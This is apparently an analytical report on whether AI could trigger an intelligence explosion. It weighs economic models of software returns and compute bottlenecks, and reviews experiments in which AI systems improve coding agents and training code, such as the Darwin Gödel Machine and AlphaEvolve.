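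As software approaches its limit, r falls. Forethought assumes that every doubling of software subtracts the same amount from r, until r reaches zero at the limit. An r that starts at 1.2 then falls below 1 after one-sixth of the doublings between the starting efficiency and the limit. If the limit is 10¹¹ times the starting efficiency, acceleration ends after a roughly 70-fold gain. An r that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for more than 70% of the doublings. Forethought chose a straight-line decline for simplicity and says it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or they might collapse early because further gains need huge experiments.

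The simulation runs many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18% at least ten years do (Forethought rounds these to 60% and 20%). A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, from software and hardware combined. Forethought assumes that software provided half of that progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT.

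Much of the headline result comes from the initial speed-up. The table compares the simulation with a simpler calculation in which progress jumps by a factor drawn from Forethought's range of 2 to 32, then stays at that pace without reaching a limit.

| Outcome | Initial speed-up only | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 60% | 57% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 17% | 18% |
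| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 21% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, the runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows down. The 60% figure is therefore mainly a forecast of how much a sudden abundance of AI researchers would speed up software research, and it is little evidence of whether the feedback loop would then keep accelerating progress. The loop greatly affects only the four-month results, which are also closer to what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion.

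The range for the initial speed-up is a judgement based on small surveys, a simple equation and estimates of particular gains, because nobody has observed a laboratory with 900 times its usual research labour. The distance to the limits, the way r declines and the equal split between software and hardware are also assumptions. The measured inputs are the historical r for image recognition, the rates at which training efficiency improved and the growth of compute. All three come from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing.

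The result also depends on the starting point. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of three years' progress in one year stays almost the same, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from about one in five to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to the higher r and more distant limits in this variant, which starts before AI has used up the easier improvements. Forethought still describes ten years' progress in one year as somewhat unlikely.

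Thirty years of progress in one year would require about 30 factors of ten of further software improvement, or a major change in how AI works. The simulation does not model such a change, or the possibility that current methods stop improving soon after AI takes over the research. The fastest and slowest outcomes are therefore probably both more likely than its results suggest.

Better data could narrow the range for r before full automation. Eth and Davidson propose that AI companies continuously measure their own software progress and disclose it to trusted outside parties. Those records would cover current language models, for which the published estimates of r are weakest. They would be more useful if they listed both the compute used for experiments and the number of researchers, since the two have grown together for as long as anyone has estimated r for AI.

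## Whether software can improve without more hardware

A developer running millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would probably have more ideas than those chips could test. Machine learning is largely experimental. Researchers can seldom predict whether a change to a network's design will help, so they have to train a network with the change, which takes compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. The sceptic's case, which the paper goes on to answer, is that AI researchers could make better use of each experiment only up to a point. After that, each improvement would need more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find, and more thinking could not replace those experiments.

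### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use a formula in which it stays the same whatever the mix of inputs, known as the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

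Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times the labour with the same compute raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. More labour shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at 0.5, so output can't more than double, however much labour is added. Similarly, if a job has two equally long stages and only one can be sped up, the whole job can't go more than twice as fast.

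The table shows research output for other elasticities, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term grows without limit and there is no ceiling. In principle, thinking could then replace experiments altogether. Forethought gives the extreme example of a vast number of AI researchers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which it accepts is not feasible. The researchers would themselves run on chips, so this would use far more compute than it saved.

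Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu put the CES formula into Jones's equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and worked out when growth would run away with compute fixed. In terms of r, the returns to software research, there are three cases:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1.
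- If σ is below 1, past discoveries must make new ones easier to find.

The condition for σ below 1 is very hard to meet. If discoveries made further ones easier in this way, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The condition for σ equal to 1 is also hard to meet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If that share is labour's weight, r has to exceed 3, which is higher than most estimates for software.

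These conditions concern growth that keeps accelerating. Even with a ceiling, progress could speed up sharply for a time. At an elasticity of 0.83, for instance, research could run up to 32 times as fast, fitting a year's work into about 11 days, until diminishing returns slowed it down.

### Evidence from factories and AI companies

Sceptics have used estimates of σ from other industries. Forethought quotes a post by Epoch AI that uses an elasticity of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concludes that a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought objects that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in such studies, whereas a software explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of additional workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend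 to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, whereas AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.

Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1 for AI research, mainly because it finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than ten times. It adds that the choice of σ within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that it matters sooner, since 1,000 times the labour gives an output of 10 if σ is 0.83 and 32 if σ is 1.

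Whitfill and Wu looked for direct evidence in data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using a lot more compute per employee, compute is probably a good substitute for labour. For example, at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute increases compute per employee by 28%, while at an elasticity of zero the same rise has no effect.

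Two analyses of the data give different elasticities. The first treats raw compute as the input and gives 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling. The second replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, those comparable in size to the company's largest training runs, and gives −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

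The results conflict because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of a calculation halves but the largest models need ten times as many calculations, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Wages fell as a share of spending over the period, which suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute if we measure the price per calculation, but that they could not do without experiments if we measure the price per experiment.

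| Data | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. But the 0.89 estimate is below 1, so output would again have a ceiling, though a high one: about 325 times the starting output with equal weights.

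The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the second analysis has no data on how companies respond when that number changes. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

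Other figures also involved guesswork. The headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff, many wage figures came from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used. All four companies were also scaling up their training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices. Whitfill and Wu urge caution, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

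### Cheaper and better experiments

The choice between the two analyses depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they don't, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a network of a given ability also halves the compute needed to experiment on such networks. Eth and Davidson imagine algorithms so efficient that a laptop could train a system of GPT-3's size, so every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Software progress would then increase the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers. Neither input would be fixed, so the ceiling on output would disappear. In the worked case, ten times as many researchers running ten times as many experiments produce ten times the output, even at an elasticity of 0.5.

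A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments show how to improve the best systems. Better algorithms do not let developers run more of these experiments, because developers also use the algorithms to make frontier systems more capable. Forethought answers that software progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is good evidence that researchers do not need a constant supply of full-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute was still growing rapidly.

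Researchers can also extrapolate from small models. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers could do this for any new idea, the same chips could run a thousand times as many informative experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant multiplier like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. To keep the bottleneck from returning, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of a full-sized run.

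Abundant labour could also make experiments more informative. Eth and Davidson suggest AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts, choose the most promising tests, and stop each run as soon as its result is clear. Suppose bugs ruin half of a laboratory's experiments and the rest run twice as long as they need to. Fixing both problems would give four times as many useful results from the same chips, but there would then be no further gains of this kind.

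Some kinds of research need little compute, including writing better prompts, brief additional training, and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a task). Forethought argues that the compute bottleneck can stop an explosion only if it blocks every route to better AI, because developers would switch to whichever route needed the least compute. This is a fair objection to a general proof that progress must stop, but the routes that need the least compute may also have the least room for improvement.

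AI systems doing research would also need the same chips as the experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves for future research the question of how developers would divide compute among its various uses.

Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. For this estimate, a software explosion means effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware.

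### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if an idea's value depends on the size of the model. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes a hypothetical innovation that halves the compute needed to train a network with 100,000 parameters but cuts it tenfold for one with 10¹⁵.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect in language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. The components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. According to published results, other innovations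 added less than another tenfold, so the total gain at small scale was under a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by training networks of different sizes and comparing transformers with LSTMs, an earlier type of network for language. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. A better rule for dividing compute between larger networks and more text also became more valuable as models grew. When they extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and the better rule made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

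Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas that became more valuable as compute grew. That part of the progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. However, the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so applying the results to much larger models is a long extrapolation. The transformer also beat the LSTM at the smallest sizes compared, so a small experiment could have identified the better design, even if it understated how valuable that design would be at larger scales.

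*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises these findings as efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Forethought's simulation multiplied r by 9/16 to allow for this kind of gap. The two language-model rates would instead give a factor of about 0.44, lowering the simulation's final r from 1.2 to about 0.9. The two comparisons do not measure quite the same thing, but the substitution shows that r could easily be below 1.

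An extreme version of scale dependence would stop software progress completely. Usually, researchers model capability as algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, A × T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the alternative

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving A any further does nothing until the developer has more compute.

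The same paper replies that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

### Measuring the bottleneck

A randomised experiment could estimate the elasticity more reliably than company accounts. Whitfill and Wu plan such trials, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This experiment would be expensive, so the paper also suggests using AI labour in place of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

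The survey would probably not be precise enough. With equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 1.41 at 1, and by 1.46 at 2. Few managers could judge such small differences. A hundredfold increase in labour would multiply output by 1.98, 10 and 30 at the same three elasticities, and these results are easy to tell apart. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it might be able to run a hundred times as many AI agents on a small project.

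Separate experiments would have to measure how software gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls for direct evidence of how much capability has risen at each of several fixed training budgets. If the gains were similar at every budget, researchers could rely more on small experiments.

### The time needed for training

Even a developer with enough compute for every experiment has to wait for new models to finish training. Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025 that pretraining, the first phase, in which a model acquires most of its abilities, took several months. The fine-tuning that follows was much shorter but was becoming longer and more important.

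Eth and Davidson expect this delay to postpone a software explosion but not prevent it. Developers could make some improvements without retraining, for example through scaffolding or by modifying parts of an existing model. They could also use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the developer uses a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system. Two more such rounds would cut the run to about two days, but the three rounds together require a 27,000-fold gain in efficiency.

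Developers also have some choice over how long a training run lasts, and they weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of compute. During very rapid progress, a system that took three months to train might be out of date by the time it was ready, so they would prefer shorter runs. On fixed chips, however, a run a tenth as long has only a tenth of the compute, and better software has to make up the difference. If runs cannot become arbitrarily short, Ord's theorem rules out singular growth, but progress could still be very fast.

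### Three feedback loops

In reality, chips would keep improving after AI took over research. The table compares the software loop with the two hardware loops, chip design and chip production.

| Loop | What has to happen before an improvement speeds up research | Physical needs | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Testing, and sometimes a training run of several months | Existing chips and electricity | Training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months (2012–2023) |
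| Chip design | Factories make the new chips and developers install them | Materials, manufacturing equipment and factory time | Energy efficiency of AI chips doubled about every 2.7 years |
| Chip production | Companies build and equip factories, which then make more chips | Land, construction, equipment and power | Total AI computing capacity doubles about every 7 months, partly because of better chips |

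The last column measures growth, not the speed of feedback. Computing capacity has recently grown about as fast as software efficiency because companies have invested heavily in chips, but a hardware improvement still takes much longer than a software improvement to speed up research.

If the elasticity is below 1, the slower loops eventually determine how fast software improves. In the worked case, research output with unlimited labour is 2K, so doubling the number of chips doubles the output. If the number of chips grew at a steady exponential rate, software efficiency would settle into steady exponential growth too. For software to keep accelerating, the supply of chips would also have to accelerate. AI could make this happen by earning money to buy more chips, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expects such economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Because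 hardware would probably keep growing, Eth and Davidson think an intelligence explosion of some kind is more likely than an analysis of software alone implies.

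## Experiments on AI systems that improve AI

The estimates of how research responds to extra labour or compute are based on research done by people. Since 2025, several groups have run small versions of the feedback loop, in which an AI system changes part of an AI system and the researchers measure the result. To support the singularity hypothesis, a result must show that the improved system is better at making the next improvement, as well as scoring higher on some task.

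Most published work does not test this. Nearly all of the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed concern what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside measure. In the simplest case, a language model criticises and revises its own answer. The survey cites an influential finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning this way without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation by nine models, revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. Any improvement disappears when the task ends. Improvements can build on each other only if the system changes something that lasts, such as the program around the model, the code used to train it, or the model itself.

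### Programs around a fixed model

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets it run commands and edit files. The model never changes, but the program does:

1. The system starts with an archive that contains one simple agent.
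2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring. Every agent has some chance of being picked.
3. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
4. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt up to 200.
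6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The researchers ran this loop for 80 rounds, each producing one agent. They used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench consists of changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot consists mostly of shorter problems in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the loop with one part removed.

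| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Builds only on the latest agent | 23% | 14% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Builds only on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

The third row is the most relevant to the singularity hypothesis. In that version, the original agent designed every new agent, so improved agents never did the designing. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so almost two-thirds of the gain needed no recursion. The remaining 11 points are evidence that improved agents were better at making improvements. The share of new agents that could still edit code also supports this: it was 51% in the full system and 33% when the original agent made every change.

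The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the system chose its best agents partly by their results on the same tasks. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 31% of the full set.

The useful changes were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view a file by line instead of all at once, to replace part of a file without rewriting the rest, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Making several attempts uses more computation per task, which matters when the stock of chips is fixed. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source human-designed agent for SWE-bench, but worse than the best proprietary ones. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a longer run would have closed the gap. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks. With two rounds running at a time, each new agent took roughly eight hours.

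They also moved the evolved agents to other language models.

| Tasks | Model inside the agent | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
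| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the evolved program helped a newer model more than the one it had evolved with. But on Polyglot, the gain almost vanished with the stronger models, perhaps because the new features made up for weaknesses those models lacked. Some improvements to the surrounding program may therefore become worthless when developers train a better model.

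### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on changing an agent's code being a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving agents. Getting better at writing poetry would not help in this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also point out that the original system looked for improvements by following a fixed procedure written by people. In their successor system, agents can edit the procedure that modifies them.

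They then directly measured how well an agent improves other agents. Under their metric, imp@50, an agent has 50 rounds to produce better agents for a task, and the result is how far the best one's test score rises above the starting score. The agent making the changes stays the same throughout, so the metric isolates its skill at improving others. The task was grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, a task none of the agents had worked on before.

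The original agent had a median imp@50 of zero across five runs. Agents that had evolved under the older system to review papers and design rewards for robots also scored about zero. Agents that had evolved on the same two tasks under the new system achieved a large gain, nearly all of it from the part that modifies agents. These agents had added a permanent memory and a way to track which changes had helped, both useful for almost any task.

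This is the clearest sign in these experiments of an AI system becoming a better improver in a way that carries over to new work, but the low starting point makes it look more dramatic than it is. The first agent scored zero at grading because its answers were not in the required format, so learning the format could account for a good part of the rise. On paper review and robot rewards, the new system scored 0.71 and 0.37, compared with 0.59 and 0.35 for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to each task by hand. Neither difference was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

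Other successors change how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. This measure is closer to what the hypothesis requires, because an agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, so it does not need a separate search beforehand.

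Open-ended search can also degenerate, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a growing need to control such systems so that they keep improving. In the second row of the Darwin Gödel Machine's results, for example, the system kept only its latest version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. After 80 rounds, it had gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

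### Code used in training

Better training code can give the next model more effective compute from the same chips, so this loop is closer to the one in the economic models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-documented example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that evolves programs for any problem where a computer can score the answers:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that turns the program's performance into one or more numbers.
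2. AlphaEvolve selects a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs and their scores, and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models propose specific edits. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many ideas, and a slower one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, supplies fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, usually on easy tests before hard ones.
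5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which keeps a variety of good programs and not only the best.

The loop then returns to the second step. In tests with parts removed, AlphaEvolve did worse when it restarted from the original program every time, or when it used only a small language model. The second finding means that a better model makes AlphaEvolve better at improving programs. For this to create a feedback loop, AlphaEvolve's discoveries also have to make the next model better.

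AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip, which made the kernel run 23% faster. These figures imply that even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%, because the original took up only that share of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up one part of a model used for inference by 32%, and an early version found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

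Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's gains moderate and say that each cycle of the feedback loop takes months. If each cycle took three months and cut training time by another 1%, halving the time would take 69 cycles, or about 17 years. AlphaEvolve's other discoveries would shorten this. For comparison, human-led research doubled the efficiency of training language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

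AlphaEvolve saved more human effort than compute. It optimised the kernel in days. Novikov and colleagues estimated that the same work would take engineers several months, while Google DeepMind's public announcement that week, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), estimated weeks. Either way, engineers could optimise more kernels, or do so more often.

The compute needed to test candidates limits what AlphaEvolve can work on. Novikov and colleagues say that it can use around 100 compute-hours to test one candidate, and that it needs thousands of samples from language models where an earlier system needed millions. At 100 hours each, testing 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours. A large company could do that, but it could not feasibly test 1,000 methods for training a frontier model with a full training run each. A search for such methods therefore has to rely on small experiments, whose results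 may not hold at larger scales.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system had also found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, a job that had taken people months. Some customers reported much larger gains than the 1% for Gemini. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made both training and inference about four times as fast for models that simulate molecules. These are the companies' own figures. *AlphaEvolve* gives no figure for how much the system has improved its own successors.

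*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method does not depend on Google's models.

An Anthropic test of the same kind of work shows much faster progress. The company gives its models code for training a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The speed-up they achieved rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If the speed-up on this test measured a model's ability to speed up AI research, that ability would have grown about 17-fold in eleven months.

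But the score depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has. A model that makes slow code 52 times as fast cannot speed up the result by another factor of 52, and experts have already worked for years to optimize the code that trains frontier models. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of one Gemini kernel may be a better guide to how much that code can still improve, although it used weaker models than those available in 2026. Anthropic's test shows that newer models are much better at one task in AI development. It does not show a closed loop, because people directed the development of each new model, and the models did not improve simply by applying their earlier speed-ups.

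### The model itself

A fixed model limits how much the program around it can improve. Changing the model should remove that limit, but experiments of this kind require the most computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own language model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because of the computation and complexity involved.

Many experiments let a model train on data, rewards or problems that it generates itself. Chen and colleagues count 340 papers of this kind. Such training works best where answers can be checked, but even there the model usually gets better at solving problems, not at devising training methods. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess, but its training algorithm remained as people had written it.

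Novikov and colleagues suggest connecting the two kinds of improvement by training the next language model to produce directly the kind of results that the current one reaches only through AlphaEvolve's long search. The new model would then be a better starting point for the next version of AlphaEvolve. They present this as a natural next step and expect it to help, but they did not test it.

### AI systems as researchers

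Speeding up code is only one part of AI research. Researchers also have to choose a question, design experiments that answer it and judge what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process with research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers assessed the two results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

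Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question. Even so, the results fit the other evidence. The agents could do work that a computer can test, such as making code run, but their judgement about what counts as a good answer did not satisfy experts. If that weakness persists, people will do a growing share of the work as engineering gets faster, and the speed of the whole process will depend on them.

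Direct measurement matters because programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial published in July 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

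That trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a follow-up later that year and published its first results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the true saving was probably larger. Some developers would no longer take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least.

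The original trial's most lasting lesson is that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their own work. Claims by developers or companies that AI has made them faster therefore need support from independent measurements. Even measured time savings on programming tasks would not show how much AI progress had accelerated, because programming is only part of AI development. Similarly, a 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

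### Fixed goals and few rounds

In all of the self-improvement experiments, people chose the goal and how to measure it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it produced valid solutions, although Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement said that most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. External mathematicians also suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its early discoveries, and advised on how to state them. An AI system that ran its own research programme would have to do this work too, and notice when a measure had stopped being useful.

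Clear scores also favour small improvements to existing solutions. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. Several of its records improved on the old ones by very small margins. It raised the known number of spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, and lowered the known bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which Novikov and colleagues describe as the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. A search like this might find many more such gains in AI software, but nobody has shown that it could find something as valuable as the transformer, whose advantages grew with scale.

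These experiments also run for few rounds. An archive of eighty agents represents fewer than eighty successive generations, because many of the agents are siblings or belong to dead-end branches. AlphaEvolve's program for finding faster matrix multiplications needed 15 successive changes, while the hundredfold rise in Chalmers' argument takes 49 generations. An experiment that compares a starting agent with one improved agent can show that feedback exists, but not whether it is strengthening or fading.

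The imp@50 metric could help to answer this. Researchers could give agents from successive generations the same starting program, unfamiliar task and amount of compute, then measure how much each agent improved the program. If later agents consistently made larger improvements, this would be direct evidence that the ability to make improvements was growing. If the gains levelled off, the loop would be reaching a limit, possibly set by the fixed model inside the agents. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with models that the agents had helped to train, which would be much more expensive. Leading AI companies are best placed to do this, but outsiders might not know if they had, because, as Chen and colleagues note, their internal work is visible only through what they choose to publish.

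## What AI laboratories and their researchers report

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. The shares are large and have risen quickly, but they don't measure how fast the models improve, which is what the singularity hypothesis is about. In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of the pace of improvement at Anthropic, based largely on data the company has not released.

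### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than four-fifths of Anthropic's code in May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* The share had been in the "low single-digits" before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a version that works as a software engineer. According to an Anthropic figure cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

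Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. The Decoder reports that the company used 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for a model from six months earlier. The choice of moments favours the model because the person had made a poor decision in every one, so a model with worse judgement than the staff overall could still do well. With 129 cases, the 64% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

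Anthropic's broadest measure is an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work and people supervise it only at a high level. Chan and colleagues give the share as 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The futurist Ramez Naam, citing the same data in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reports that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

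Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model that reads a project's record may give too much credit to the AI that typed the code and too little to a person whose idea arose outside that record. The share also depends on how the company splits its work into tasks. Neither problem easily explains a rise from 1% to 26% in five months, unless the raters or definitions changed, but both make the size of the share hard to interpret.

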